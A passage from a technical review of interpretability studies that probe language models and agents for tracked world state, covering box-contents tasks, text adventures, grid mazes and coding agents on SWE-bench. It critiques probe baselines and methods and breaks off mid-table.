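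Kim and Schuster designed their task partly because an earlier result had turned out to be weak. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas probed two language models that read about beakers of coloured liquid, and decoded the state of 75 to 76% of the entities. Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of the beakers still had their initial contents when probed, and another 24.9% had been emptied. The probe was 86.8% accurate on those easy cases and 3.1% on the rest.

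The box task avoids that problem because no operation empties a box in one step. One variant adds instructions to move "the contents" of one box into another without naming the objects. To follow such an instruction, a model must already have a record of what is in the first box or work it out from earlier sentences.

### Where is everything, and what is in this box?

Tang and colleagues tested the two strategies directly with the box task. In one example, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and jar in Box 2, while the other four boxes hold one object each. Three sentences then put a watch into Box 1, remove the jar, and move the apple to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to complete it with the peach, the watch and the apple.

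At that final "the", the team trained three sets of linear probes, each with one probe per possible object:

- Global probes had to say which of the seven boxes the object was in, or that it was in none. Chance was about 0.12.
- Local probes had to say whether the object was in the box that the question asked about. Chance was about 0.5.
- Mention probes had to say only whether the text had named the object.

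The scores count only objects that the text mentions, since more than 90 others are absent and easy to classify. In CodeLlama-13B, global accuracy stayed below 0.3, while local accuracy came close to 0.9. The mention probes did well, so the final token contained information about the objects in the other boxes, but little about which box each was in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The local result is less impressive than the distance from 0.5 suggests. In the example, a probe that always answered "not in the box" would be right about six of the nine mentioned objects for Box 1, and about eight of nine for Box 2. Recall (the share of the objects in the box that the probe finds) and precision (the share of its "in the box" answers that are right) are more informative. The team reported both for local probes on CodeLlama-13B at different tokens:

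| Token where the probe reads | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

At the box number in an operation, the probe missed most of what was in the box, and most of the objects it placed in the box were not there, even though its accuracy was almost as high as at the final "the". The probe could decode the contents reasonably well only within the last few words, when the model was about to name them.

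Tang and colleagues found no sign that the model replays the operations one by one inside that last token as the vector passes through the layers. If it did, the earlier contents of Box 1 should be easiest to decode in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. They trained probes for each earlier state and found that these states were harder to decode than the final one but were decodable at about the same depth, as one would expect if the model combined all the relevant sentences in parallel.

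A weakness of the study is that its probing prompts gave no worked examples, and the models did badly at the task in that format. CodeLlama-13B listed the exact contents of non-empty boxes less than 30% of the time, however many operations had affected the box. Llama-3.1-70B got 28.8% right after one relevant operation, but 91.3% when the prompt included two worked examples. The test across layers partly avoids this problem because it used only cases that the model had answered correctly. But nobody has run the global probes on Llama-3.1-70B with worked examples in the prompt, and it might represent more in that format.

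### The removal tag

If a model collects the relevant sentences only at the end, it needs some way to leave out objects that an operation has removed. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks these objects as removed. They trained probes to classify each combination of object and box as absent, present or removed, and found a "removed" signal in early layers, at both the object's name and the box number in the removal sentence.

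Only the signal at the object's name affected the answer. When the team erased it, the model started listing the removed object again. Erasing the signal at the box number had no such effect, although the probes were more accurate there. The model therefore seems to record that the jar is gone, not that the jar has left Box 2. This shortcut causes no errors in the original task, because each object exists only once.

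The team predicted that the shortcut would fail in three situations missing from the original task and wrote 300 test texts for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly suppressed the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
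| The text removes a peach, then puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag in the failed cases restored the missing object 59 to 74% of the time in the first two situations. It worked less well for the peach (24% and 50%), where the model also has to get the order of the operations right. Agents often meet these situations, such as when a coding agent deletes `config.json` from one folder while another folder has a file of the same name, or deletes a file and later creates it again. Whether agents make the same mistake there is untested, but a record attached only to the name would produce it.

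The probe's accuracy at the box number fell steadily for later operations, while its accuracy at the object's name stayed fairly level. A researcher who measured only the box number would have seen the decodable state fade and missed the steadier signal that the model used.

### Swapping two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, studied an operation that changes two boxes at once. Suppose the text about the apple and the peach continues: "Swap the items of the red box and the blue box." A model with a running record would now store the peach with the red box and the apple with the blue one. The alternative is to leave both original bindings alone and remember the swap as a rule:

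ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, and ρ(k) = k for every other pair.

When asked about the red box, whose binding ID is 0, the model applies the rule, gets 1, and retrieves the object labeled 1, the peach.

The evidence favours this second account, despite the word "rebinding" in the title. In a test with three boxes, Oh and Demberg copied activations between texts with different arrangements. If the model had stored the whole new arrangement by the end of the swap sentence, copying the activation from there should have changed its answers about all three boxes. It mainly changed the answer about one. Copying the activation at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for every box. Some information about the swap was therefore present before the question, but the model worked out the new arrangement mostly while answering.

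In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of these heads selects which pair to read from. Shifting the binding ID in their queries moved their attention to the other pair, and shifting the keys to match cancelled the effect, as expected if the heads match binding IDs between queries and keys. In the two Llama models, the keys carried most of the information and the effects did not cancel, so the details differ between models. Most of the experiments used a single swap, which is much simpler than a typical agent task.

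*Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) also reports that the original model does not retrieve the updated state from the tokens of the operation, but a separately trained reader could recover that state from the keys and values stored there. This need not contradict the poor scores that Tang and colleagues got at the box numbers, because their probes there were linear and read only the last layer, while the model stores keys and values at every layer. The updated state may therefore be present early on even if the model never uses it.

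### Models that do compute every state

The clearest evidence for a running record comes from models trained to produce one. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models to output the current order of three or five objects after each shuffle in a sequence of 100. The models did this almost perfectly for sequences up to roughly the training length, but failed abruptly on longer ones.

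Even these models combined shuffles in groups rather than updating the order one shuffle at a time. Consecutive shuffles can be grouped in any way, so the effect of a, b, c and d is the effect of (a then b) followed by the effect of (c then d). In such a scheme, each position represents the combined effect of the last two shuffles after the first layer, the last four after the second, and the last 2^l after layer l. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, since 2^7 = 128, whereas a transformer that computed each state from the one before it would need about one layer per shuffle.

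Probe accuracy for the current order rose roughly exponentially with depth, as this scheme predicts, and experiments that copied activations between sequences also supported it. Some models added a shortcut. They first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then worked out the rest in the same way.

In such a model, the last position of a long sequence doesn't hold the complete state until the final step of the scheme. One layer earlier, it may represent the combined effect of the last 64 shuffles but not the current order. A probe for the current order would fail there even though the computation was proceeding correctly.

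### Stored links

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) asked the related question of whether a model infers new facts as it reads or only when asked. For example, a model told that Alice's daughter is Beth and that Beth's daughter is Carol might infer on reading about Carol that she is Alice's granddaughter, and store that result. Or it might store the two links and combine them when someone asks.

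The team tested these possibilities by swapping activations between two runs of the model. The first run used the text above, and the second used a text in which Beth is Alice's mother and Carol is still Beth's daughter. They then replaced the first run's activations for the second sentence with those from the second run. If the activations at "Carol" already contained Carol's place in the whole family, the model should now treat Carol as Alice's sister. If they contained only the link to Beth, Carol should remain Alice's granddaughter. Across 11 models and 14 kinds of relation, wherever a model could do the task, its answers generally fit the view that the activations contain only the stated link. The exceptions were mostly family trees, where answers shifted towards the second text and sometimes matched it closely, which suggests that models work out some consequences in advance.

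Another experiment shows that the stored links need not form one consistent map. The team replaced a few of the values stored for Alice's name with values from a text about someone called Daisy. With the same edited activations, the model gave incompatible answers depending on the direction of the question. It still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now named Daisy as Beth's mother.

None of these relations changed over time, so the experiments don't test updating. But they matter for choosing what to probe. An agent may have read that the desk is in the study and that the key is in the desk. A probe for "the key is in the study" could fail because the model has not combined the two facts, even if it would combine them immediately when asked to fetch the key.

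### Why the results differ

The main difference is probably the task. In training, the shuffling models needed the current order at every position to be accurate, and Othello-GPT needed the state of the board for every move. A model reading about boxes needs only the contents of the box it is asked about, and only at the end.

Tang and colleagues suggest a second reason. Their operations name the objects they move, so the answer is always a word the model can find in the text and copy. A shuffle such as "first to fourth place" does not identify the item in first place. Kim and Schuster's instruction to move "the contents" of a box would test this explanation, because it names no objects, but Tang and colleagues did not include it in their probing experiments. Agents use both kinds of operation. For example, `mv report.txt archive/` names the file it moves, but with `mv drafts/* archive/`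 the agent has to know or look up what was in the folder.

Rebuilding the state on demand also has limits. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) found that transformers needed more layers to track longer sequences of a hard kind of permutation, so a model with a fixed number of layers can combine only a limited number of changes in one pass. *WMIP* (2026) found a similar limit in the behaviour of 18 language models. When they had to answer without writing down intermediate steps, their accuracy fell as updates accumulated, even though every update was still in the prompt.

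Agents can write down intermediate steps, which helps, but written reasoning may not follow the order of events either. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that gathered all the updates to one person's position and added them up, skipping the other people's moves in between. So an agent's notes may be complete for one file but contain nothing current about the others.

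### Which token, and which question

The box experiments suggest that the brass key's location may never have been decodable at the last token of step 15, but may still be available from the tokens of step 3, when the agent put the key in the drawer.

Later text cannot change the activations at those earlier tokens, because a transformer of this kind computes the activations at each token only from that token and the ones before it. As long as the program keeps that part of the context unchanged, a probe at those tokens will give the same reading at step 4 and at step 23. A decline during the episode can therefore appear only at newer tokens, and it would mean that the model is carrying less of the information forward or retrieving less of it.

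The activations of newer tokens can hold information that their text doesn't mention. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a probe recovered 60 to 70% of the digits of a passcode from the attention keys and values of a model's summary of an earlier passage, although the summary's text had nothing to do with the passcode. So a probe at step 15 may succeed, though not reliably, even if the agent has written nothing about the key since step 3.

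A researcher can test availability by copying the transcript at step 15, adding "The brass key is in the", and checking whether the model completes the sentence correctly or a probe can read the location at the last word. Using a copy leaves the real episode undisturbed. But the added words give the model a query it might never have formed by itself. Success shows that the model can find the key's location when prompted, but not whether it would look for it at step 24. A researcher can test that better by reading the activations where the agent itself begins to write about the locked chest.

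When a probe fails, researchers should also check the probe itself. In one exploratory test in *Before the Choice*, a probe that had to match activations to arbitrary labels could not reliably identify even states written out in the prompt, while a simple method that used only the text recovered them easily. The probe's failure was therefore not evidence about what the model represented. Before concluding that an agent has lost track of the key, a researcher should confirm that the same probe can read the key's location from activations just after step 3, and at tokens where the agent is plainly using that location.

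Retrieval on demand is also a reason to be cautious about the hypothesis that fading state predicts abandoned subgoals. An agent that is still trying to open the chest has reason to retrieve the key's location now and then, and each time it does, a probe at the current token should read the location more easily. An agent that has given up on the chest has no reason to retrieve the location, so the readings would fall because the agent had abandoned the subgoal, and they could fall several steps before its actions showed the change.

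## What has been decoded from models acting in text worlds and grids?

Like board games, text adventures and grid mazes have the advantage that a program tracks the exact state at every step. Unlike board games, they describe a world to the model in ordinary language and, in the later studies, give it a goal to reach.

### Beakers and a text adventure

This line of work began a year before Othello-GPT with *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), which probed the language models BART and T5 on texts about two small worlds.

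The first world, Alchemy, consists of instructions people wrote for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in a row of beakers. Each text starts by listing what every beaker holds, so the instructions determine the later contents, which the dataset records after each instruction. The second world comes from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures with rooms, containers and keys. Its simulator supplied the true facts after each series of actions. The team labeled every other fact as false, or as unknown if the player could not yet know it, such as whether an untried key fits a door. Agent studies also need the "unknown" label, or they will count a model as wrong about facts it could not have learned from its context.

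The probe compared the model's own encoding of a fact φ, a vector e(φ), with the average activation h at the words for the entity in question. Each fact was written as a sentence, such as "the second beaker has 3 red". In Alchemy the probe chose the fact with the highest score e(φ) · Wh, where W is a learned matrix. The table gives the share of entities for which the T5 probe and several baselines got every fact right.

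| Method | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Probe on T5 without training on the game texts | 74.1% | 94.3% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Assume that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Guess the entity's most common final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

The probe closed about 83% of the gap between the best simple baseline and perfect accuracy in TextWorld, but only 30% in Alchemy. The low Alchemy figure fits Kim and Schuster's later finding that the Alchemy probe was nearly always wrong about beakers that had changed without becoming empty. The probe got every fact right in 53.8% of TextWorld states and 14.3% of Alchemy states.

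Editing the activations gave better evidence that the models used this information. The team wrote pairs of texts that began identically, then emptied the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They ran the model on the first text but replaced its activations at the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. If these activations encode what the beakers contain, the model should now write as if both were empty, although neither text describes that situation. After the edit, T5's next instruction made sense with both beakers empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts.

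The probe decoded each beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that gave its initial contents. This is possible because the encoders in BART and T5 let every token draw on later tokens. The models behind most current agents don't allow this, so the result is weak evidence about where such an agent would store an updated fact. BART and T5 were also only predicting text, not pursuing a goal.

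### What the goal requires

A model with a goal may not need the whole state. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, studied which parts of it such a model keeps. They designed a task in which the model reads where some objects are and where they should end up, then writes the actions that get them there. In one example, five containers stand in a row:

| Container | Now | Goal |
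|---|---|---|
| Bucket A | car, key | car |
| Basket A (agent is here) | creature, letter | creature |
| Basket B | beer | empty |
| Crate A | coat | beer, coat |
| Basket C | crown | crown |

The agent must end up holding the objects not included in the goal, here the key and the letter. It can move one container left or right, pick up an object, or put one down.

The researchers borrowed the idea of state abstraction from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards. An abstraction φ maps each state s to a simpler description φ(s), so some states that differ in detail become the same. Each level of abstraction is defined by what two states must share before φ may merge them:

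| Level | What merged states must share | Example of a fact at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | everything | The fourth container is called Crate A |
| World dynamics | the results and rewards of every action | The coat is in the fourth container |
| Action values | Q\*(s, a) for every action a | The containers still to visit are this one, one to the left, one to the right and two to the right |
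| Best action | the best next action, π\*(s) | The next object to handle is the letter, which is within reach |

Q\*(s, a) is the highest total reward the agent can still expect after taking action a in state s. Since every extra action reduces the total reward, Q\* reflects how many steps remain. A model with only the best-action description could solve this task perfectly without being able to predict what would happen if someone moved the coat.

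In Othello, these levels are nearly the same, because one can work out most of the board from the list of legal moves. Li, Cao and Cheung therefore argue that successful probes of Othello-GPT do not show whether it tracks the board itself or only what it needs to predict a legal move.

They trained small nonlinear probes on the last token's activations while the model wrote its plan. They rescaled each score x to a recovery rate, max(x − β, 0) / (1 − β), where β is the score from guessing labels in proportion to their frequency. Llama-2-13B solved 3% of the tasks when the prompt gave it two worked examples, and 88% after fine-tuning (further training on the task). The recovery rates changed as follows:

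| Fact | Most abstract level that includes it | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container names | full state | 21% | 18% |
| Where each object is | world dynamics | 4% | 8% |
| What the agent is holding | action values | 32% | 29% |
| Where the agent is | action values | 17% | 98% |
| Which objects are within reach | action values | 44% | 91% |
| Which containers to visit | action values | 0% | 59% |
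| Next object to handle | best action | 12% | 80% |
| Direction of that object | best action | 18% | 92% |

Fine-tuning made most of the facts that guide action much easier to decode, but the rest of the world remained almost impossible to decode. Fine-tuning did not raise the recovery rate for what the agent is holding, even though the agent needs this information to know which actions are allowed. The paper counts this information among the successes, but a 29% recovery rate is weak support for that.

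The colours of objects never matter in the original task. In a further experiment, the team made a version in which the agent also has to repaint objects, and may not paint one the colour it already is. Probes recovered nothing about which colours a nearby object did not have from a model fine-tuned on the original task, but recovered 37.7% from one fine-tuned on the painting task. The object's actual colour remained almost undecodable in both (0% and 1.9%), so even the second model seems to have represented colour only in the form its decisions used, as the colours an object did not have.

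The missing object locations could be read from earlier tokens. A probe given the activations at an object's own name recovered the object's location at a rate of 95.7%, and adding the last token's activation lowered this slightly. For whether the object was within reach, the rate was 42.5% with the name alone and 92.1% with the name and last token together. The last token seems to collect the information needed for the next few actions, while other information stays at earlier tokens. Most objects in these short tasks never move, so part of the 95.7% probably reflects starting positions rather than updated ones.

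This suggests that a fact may become undecodable during an episode simply because the agent has stopped needing it. Once the agent has opened the chest, the brass key's location doesn't affect any remaining action, so a probe at the current token may fail to decode it. This is a prediction from Li, Cao and Cheung's results, since they compared different facts and different tasks and did not follow one fact as it stopped mattering. A study of state loss can avoid mistaking this for a failure by tracking both facts the goal still requires and facts it no longer requires.

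### Maps of a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model chose its own moves and had to reach a goal square on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with layouts ranging from no inner walls to a full maze.

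At every step, the prompt showed the entire current grid with one token per cell, including the agent's position, so the agent did not have to remember anything. A successful probe therefore shows that the model has gathered information from the grid in its prompt, but not whether it could keep track of a room it had left.

The agent chose fewer optimal moves on larger and denser grids, while rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. It could also handle a subgoal, fetching the key and reaching the goal in every run where a locked door blocked the way. On grids with a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs.

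To decode the map, the team recorded the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23, at the three formatting tokens just before the model starts reasoning and the three just after it finishes. The probe took an activation and the coordinates of one cell, and classified that cell as agent, goal, wall, open or padding. Padding filled out the smaller grids so that one probe could work for all sizes. Applying the probe to every cell produced what the team calls a cognitive map.

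At layer 15, before reasoning, the nonlinear probe classified around 70% of cells correctly, with a best result of 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. The linear probe reached 39.1% on the same grids. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the design of the probe makes that comparison uninformative. A linear probe with these inputs gives class c at cell (x, y) the score

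u_c · h + a_c x + b_c y + d_c,

where h is the activation and the other letters are learned weights. The activation adds the same amount at every cell. With scores of this form, the cells that the probe assigns to any one class always form a single convex patch, so it could not draw even the outer wall around an open room. It would fail on a model that encoded every cell perfectly in linear form. A separate linear probe for each cell, as in the Othello studies, would be a fair test.

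The nonlinear probe's maps were blurred. It correctly labelled 72 to 100% of agent cells and 83 to 99% of goal cells, depending on grid size, but also gave those labels to neighbouring cells. It was less reliable on walls. When the team took only the most likely cell for the agent and for the goal, the share of guesses that were exactly right fell steadily as the grids grew. But the guesses were still fewer than two steps from the true cell on average, even on 15 × 15 grids, where two random cells inside the outer wall are about 8.6 steps apart. This is good evidence that the activations encode approximate positions.

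The overall accuracy is harder to judge, because the study reports no score for an untrained network or for a probe given only the coordinates. If every grid has a solid outer wall, as those in the prompts do, a probe could classify 40 of the 121 cells on an 11 × 11 grid correctly from their coordinates alone. It would get many more right by guessing that the inner cells are open.

Probe accuracy also depended on the layer. On 11 × 11 grids, probes could already locate the goal at layer 7. They located the agent and goal more precisely at layer 15, but overall accuracy had fallen by layer 23.

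### The map after reasoning

After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map dropped from 75% to 60%, and the agent and the goal became harder to locate. But other information became easier to decode. A nonlinear probe's average error in estimating the distance to the goal fell from 3.16 to 2.67 steps.

The team also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using those from after. The earlier activations were better for predicting the first five or more moves correctly, though accuracy was low (7.3% for five moves). Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is too easy to beat because paths often continue in a straight line. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the surroundings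 and a longer plan towards choosing the next action.

This 15-point drop happened within a single step, and the grid stayed in the prompt throughout, so the drop cannot mean that the model lost access to the state. A researcher who compared a token from before reasoning at step 4 with one from after reasoning at step 23 could mistake it for forgetting. Readings from different steps are comparable only if they come from the same point in the cycle of observation, reasoning and action.

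### Do the moves fit the decoded map?

An agent may make a wrong move because it has stopped pursuing the goal or because its map of the grid is wrong. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate these cases by computing the best moves on both the decoded map and the true grid. The last column of the table gives the share of the agent's wrong moves that would have been right if the decoded map were true.

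| Grid size | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The team attributes a substantial part of the agent's failures to an inaccurate map. That may be right, but some of the agent's wrong moves will be correct on the decoded map by chance. In open space, two of the four possible moves often lie on a shortest path, so shifting the agent or the goal by a cell or two can easily turn a wrong move into a right one. The study does not estimate how often this happens by testing maps with the agent and goal displaced at random by the same distance.

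On 7 × 7 grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid, so the agent was evidently using information about the grid that the probe had missed. On 15 × 15 grids the figure was 61.1%. When the team let the decoded map include up to ten candidate positions for the agent and goal, it accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But with more candidates, more moves count as correct, so this result would be expected even from a poor map.

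Interventions did not show that the decoded map affects the agent's moves. The team took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that called for different moves and copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other, one layer at a time. In 456 attempts, the agent's move never changed. It did change when they copied all layers at once at the grid's tokens, but that is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. The activations that the probes read may therefore reflect the map without controlling the move.

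Arghal and colleagues also planned a version to test memory. The agent could see only cells within a radius of three, and each cell stayed visible once revealed. GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps, bumping into walls and heading for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger OpenAI model from late 2025, also retraced its steps and returned to known dead ends. The models reasoned mostly about the current position and seldom mentioned earlier moves. The team dropped this version because they could not tell whether the failures came from inability or from a lack of goal-directedness, so nobody probed these failures, which matter most for the hypothesis about state loss.

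### Positions and headings

Activations may encode a model's position without encoding which way it faces. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three kinds of multiple-choice question, which the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The first kind gave a chain of relations such as "A is left of B" and asked how two distant items were related. The second gave a series of turns and asked for the final heading. The third gave a series of movements and other operations on coordinates and asked for the final position.

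The team scored linear probes with R², the share of a variable's variation that the predictions explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and always predicting the average gives 0. In English, the best layers of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.37 for relations and 0.40 for final positions. These scores peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply in the last ones. The score for headings was about zero, and the model's answers about headings were also close to chance.

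Copying activations from one text into another at layers 14 to 18 shifted the model's answers towards the position in the first text, but copying them in the final layers had little effect. The model therefore used some of this information, but having it did not guarantee a good answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had almost the same probe scores as Qwen, 0.38 for relations and 0.39 for positions, yet it answered only 4% and 2% of those questions correctly, compared with 49% and 62% for Qwen. Llama's accuracy was so far below chance that it probably often failed to answer in the required format. Even so, the results show that models with similar probe scores can differ widely in task accuracy.

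### Inventories and object locations

The closest counterpart to the brass key would be a probe for what an agent carries or where it left an object in a simulated house. No such study appears to have been published for language-model agents in ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) or Minecraft. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains linear probes on agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but the probes predict success. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a Minecraft agent that works from video and has a six-second memory. They analysed its attention and altered its surroundings, and found that it would attack a villager in brown clothes under green leaves as if the villager were a tree trunk.

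*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) studies a related case, models that continue a written plan. It trains one linear probe for each fact about the state. The probe for held objects, in the container task, was the only one that fine-tuning did not improve.

The labels for a proper study would not be hard to get. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that runs alongside an ALFWorld agent and reads the same observations. It tracks the agent's location and inventory with fixed rules, and for each object it keeps a probability for every place the object might be. A researcher could use these probabilities to avoid penalising a probe for errors about the contents of a drawer the agent has never opened.

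*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) offers some guidance on which facts to probe for. It uses learned programs that condense an agent's history into a short written state. For one type of ALFWorld task, the program keeps the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target location, whether it holds the object, and the phase of the task. A goal-directed model would most plausibly represent these facts, so they are the fairest ones to probe for.

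The nearest result from a working agent is in *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), which trained linear probes on Qwen3-8B to read whether each file was locked, at the last token before the model responded. The probes' balanced accuracy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that only weighted the words in the transcript, a difference within the margin of error. Replaying the recorded commands recovered every lock exactly, so the transcript contained all the information needed. The word-based classifier beat the probe at predicting where files were, which a directory listing shows directly.

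## What has been decoded from agents that edit files and use web pages?

A code repository is harder to label than a grid or a row of boxes because it may contain thousands of files, and much of what matters about them shows only when the program runs. Silva and colleagues therefore ran the program and probed coding agents' activations for the results.

### Four facts about a program

The study tested two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on two sets of real software problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in Python, and SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in several languages. Each model attempted each task up to ten times, with at most 100 steps per attempt. These attempts produced 22,714 trajectories with 79,480 edits and 22.4 million recorded activations.

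The team checked four properties of the original program and of the version saved after each edit:

- Well-formedness: the program parses or compiles.
- Full correctness: it passes the benchmark's tests.
- Partial correctness: it fails fewer tests than at the start of the task.
- Regression: it fails at least one test that it passed at the start.

Each result served as the label until the next edit. The team trained linear probes at layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40 of the 40-layer models, with the data split by task. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

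| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Full correctness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Regression | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50 to 0.51. Most properties were easiest to decode in the middle layers. For Qwen on Verified, the AUROC for full correctness was 0.65 at layer 1, 0.83 at layer 31 and 0.75 at layer 40.

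The correctness probes also worked on the benchmark they were not trained on. At the best layer, the probes scored 0.77 and 0.78 for Qwen, and 0.65 and 0.67 for Laguna. This suggests that they had not just learned patterns specific to one set of tasks.

For well-formedness, by contrast, Laguna's probe on Pro already reached 0.76 at layer 1, where the model has done very little processing, and later layers added almost nothing. The well-formedness probes fell to near chance on the other benchmark. Silva and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to different rates of syntax failure, since over 92% of the labels were positive on Verified but only 52 to 57% on Pro. Another possibility is that the probe detected the programming language. If programs in some of Pro's languages fail the check more often, the language alone would predict the label on Pro but not on Verified, which is all Python.

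### Has the agent edited anything yet?

A probe could score well on three of the four correctness properties by recognising only whether the agent has started editing, and none of these comparisons addresses this weakness. Before the first edit, the labels for those three properties are always negative, because the original program fails the tests that the agent is supposed to fix and the agent cannot yet have improved or broken anything. Agents also tend to search and read files before they start editing, and to run tests and review their changes afterwards, so a probe could distinguish the two phases by these actions.

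A probe that detects only whether the agent has edited anything can score well at predicting whether the program passes its tests. Suppose half the tokens come before the first edit, and the program passes its tests at half of the later tokens. All the positive cases then come after the first edit, along with a third of the negative ones. The probe scores each positive case above two thirds of the negative cases and equal to the rest, so its AUROC is 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.83.

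The match with Qwen's actual score is a coincidence, but the floor for these labels could clearly be far above 0.5. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal a high floor, just as it wouldn't expose an Othello probe that reads only the move number. Transfer between benchmarks doesn't rule out a high floor either, because agents presumably explore before they edit on both benchmarks.

One of the study's own results is consistent with this. When the team dropped the last 50 steps of every run for a later experiment, Laguna's score for full correctness on Pro rose from 0.73 to about 0.82. Runs were limited to 100 steps, so the remaining activations all came from the first 50, where tokens from before the first edit should be more common. The runs in that experiment were also longer than average, so this is only weak evidence.

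A fairer score would count only tokens after the first edit. It would also compare attempts at the same task, because the activations identify the repository almost perfectly. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found this when they reanalysed these trajectories to predict failure.

### Can a probe see 25 steps ahead?

The study's most striking claim is that the activations contain information about edits the agent has not yet made. The team trained new probes to predict the label k steps later, for values of k up to 50. They call the range over which this works the agent's latent programming horizon. For full correctness in Laguna, the approximate AUROCs were:

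| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

A label changes only when the agent edits the program, and the median run has two edits in 52 steps. The label 25 steps later is therefore often the same as the current one, so a probe that decodes only the current label will seem to predict the future one.

A simple model gives the size of this effect. Let A be the probe's AUROC for the current label. Suppose the label k steps later is the current one with probability r, and otherwise a fresh draw from the same mix of labels. A probe with no foresight at all then has an AUROC of

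A_k = 0.5 + r(A − 0.5).

On Verified, Laguna's median run has 55 steps and two edits. If the edits fall at random, a stretch of 25 steps contains neither about 30% of the time. With r = 0.30 and A = 0.77, the formula gives 0.58, slightly more than the 0.55 the team measured, so foresight isn't needed to explain the result on Verified.

Pro is harder to explain this way. Laguna's median run there has four edits, so only 9% of 25-step stretches contain no edits, and the formula gives 0.53 instead of 0.65. Label persistence could account for 0.65 if r were 0.47. This is possible because many edits probably leave a failing program failing, but Silva and colleagues don't report how often the labels change. The step number may also help the probe, since an agent at step 30 is more likely than one at step 2 to have a working fix 25 steps later.

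The scores also level off, remaining above chance even 50 steps ahead. Knowledge of particular future edits should keep weakening with distance, but task difficulty stays the same throughout a run, so a probe that recognises easy tasks would produce a plateau like this one.

To separate foresight from persistence, a researcher could train a simple classifier on the true current label, the step number and the time since the last edit. A probe shows foresight only if it beats this classifier. A stricter control uses only moments when the program is failing and counts ahead in edits instead of steps. The probe must rank cases where the next edit fixes the program above cases where it doesn't. Every case has the same current label, so persistence alone scores exactly 0.5. Comparing attempts at the same task would also remove the effect of difficulty.

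Even a probe that passed might be detecting a plan the agent had already written. An agent often describes a fix before making the edit, so the researcher should also test how well a classifier can predict the outcome from the transcript.

### From test results to file contents

The four properties describe the program as a whole. Two programs with no line in common get the same labels if they pass the same tests, and an agent that has just read "all tests passed" could represent that fact without representing which files it changed. We therefore can't tell from the probes whether the agent knows what is in a given file.

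Content labels would be cheap to add, because a script could inspect the saved versions without any new agent runs. Three kinds of fact seem most useful:

| Question for the probe | Where the label comes from | Cue that the probe has to beat |
|---|---|---|
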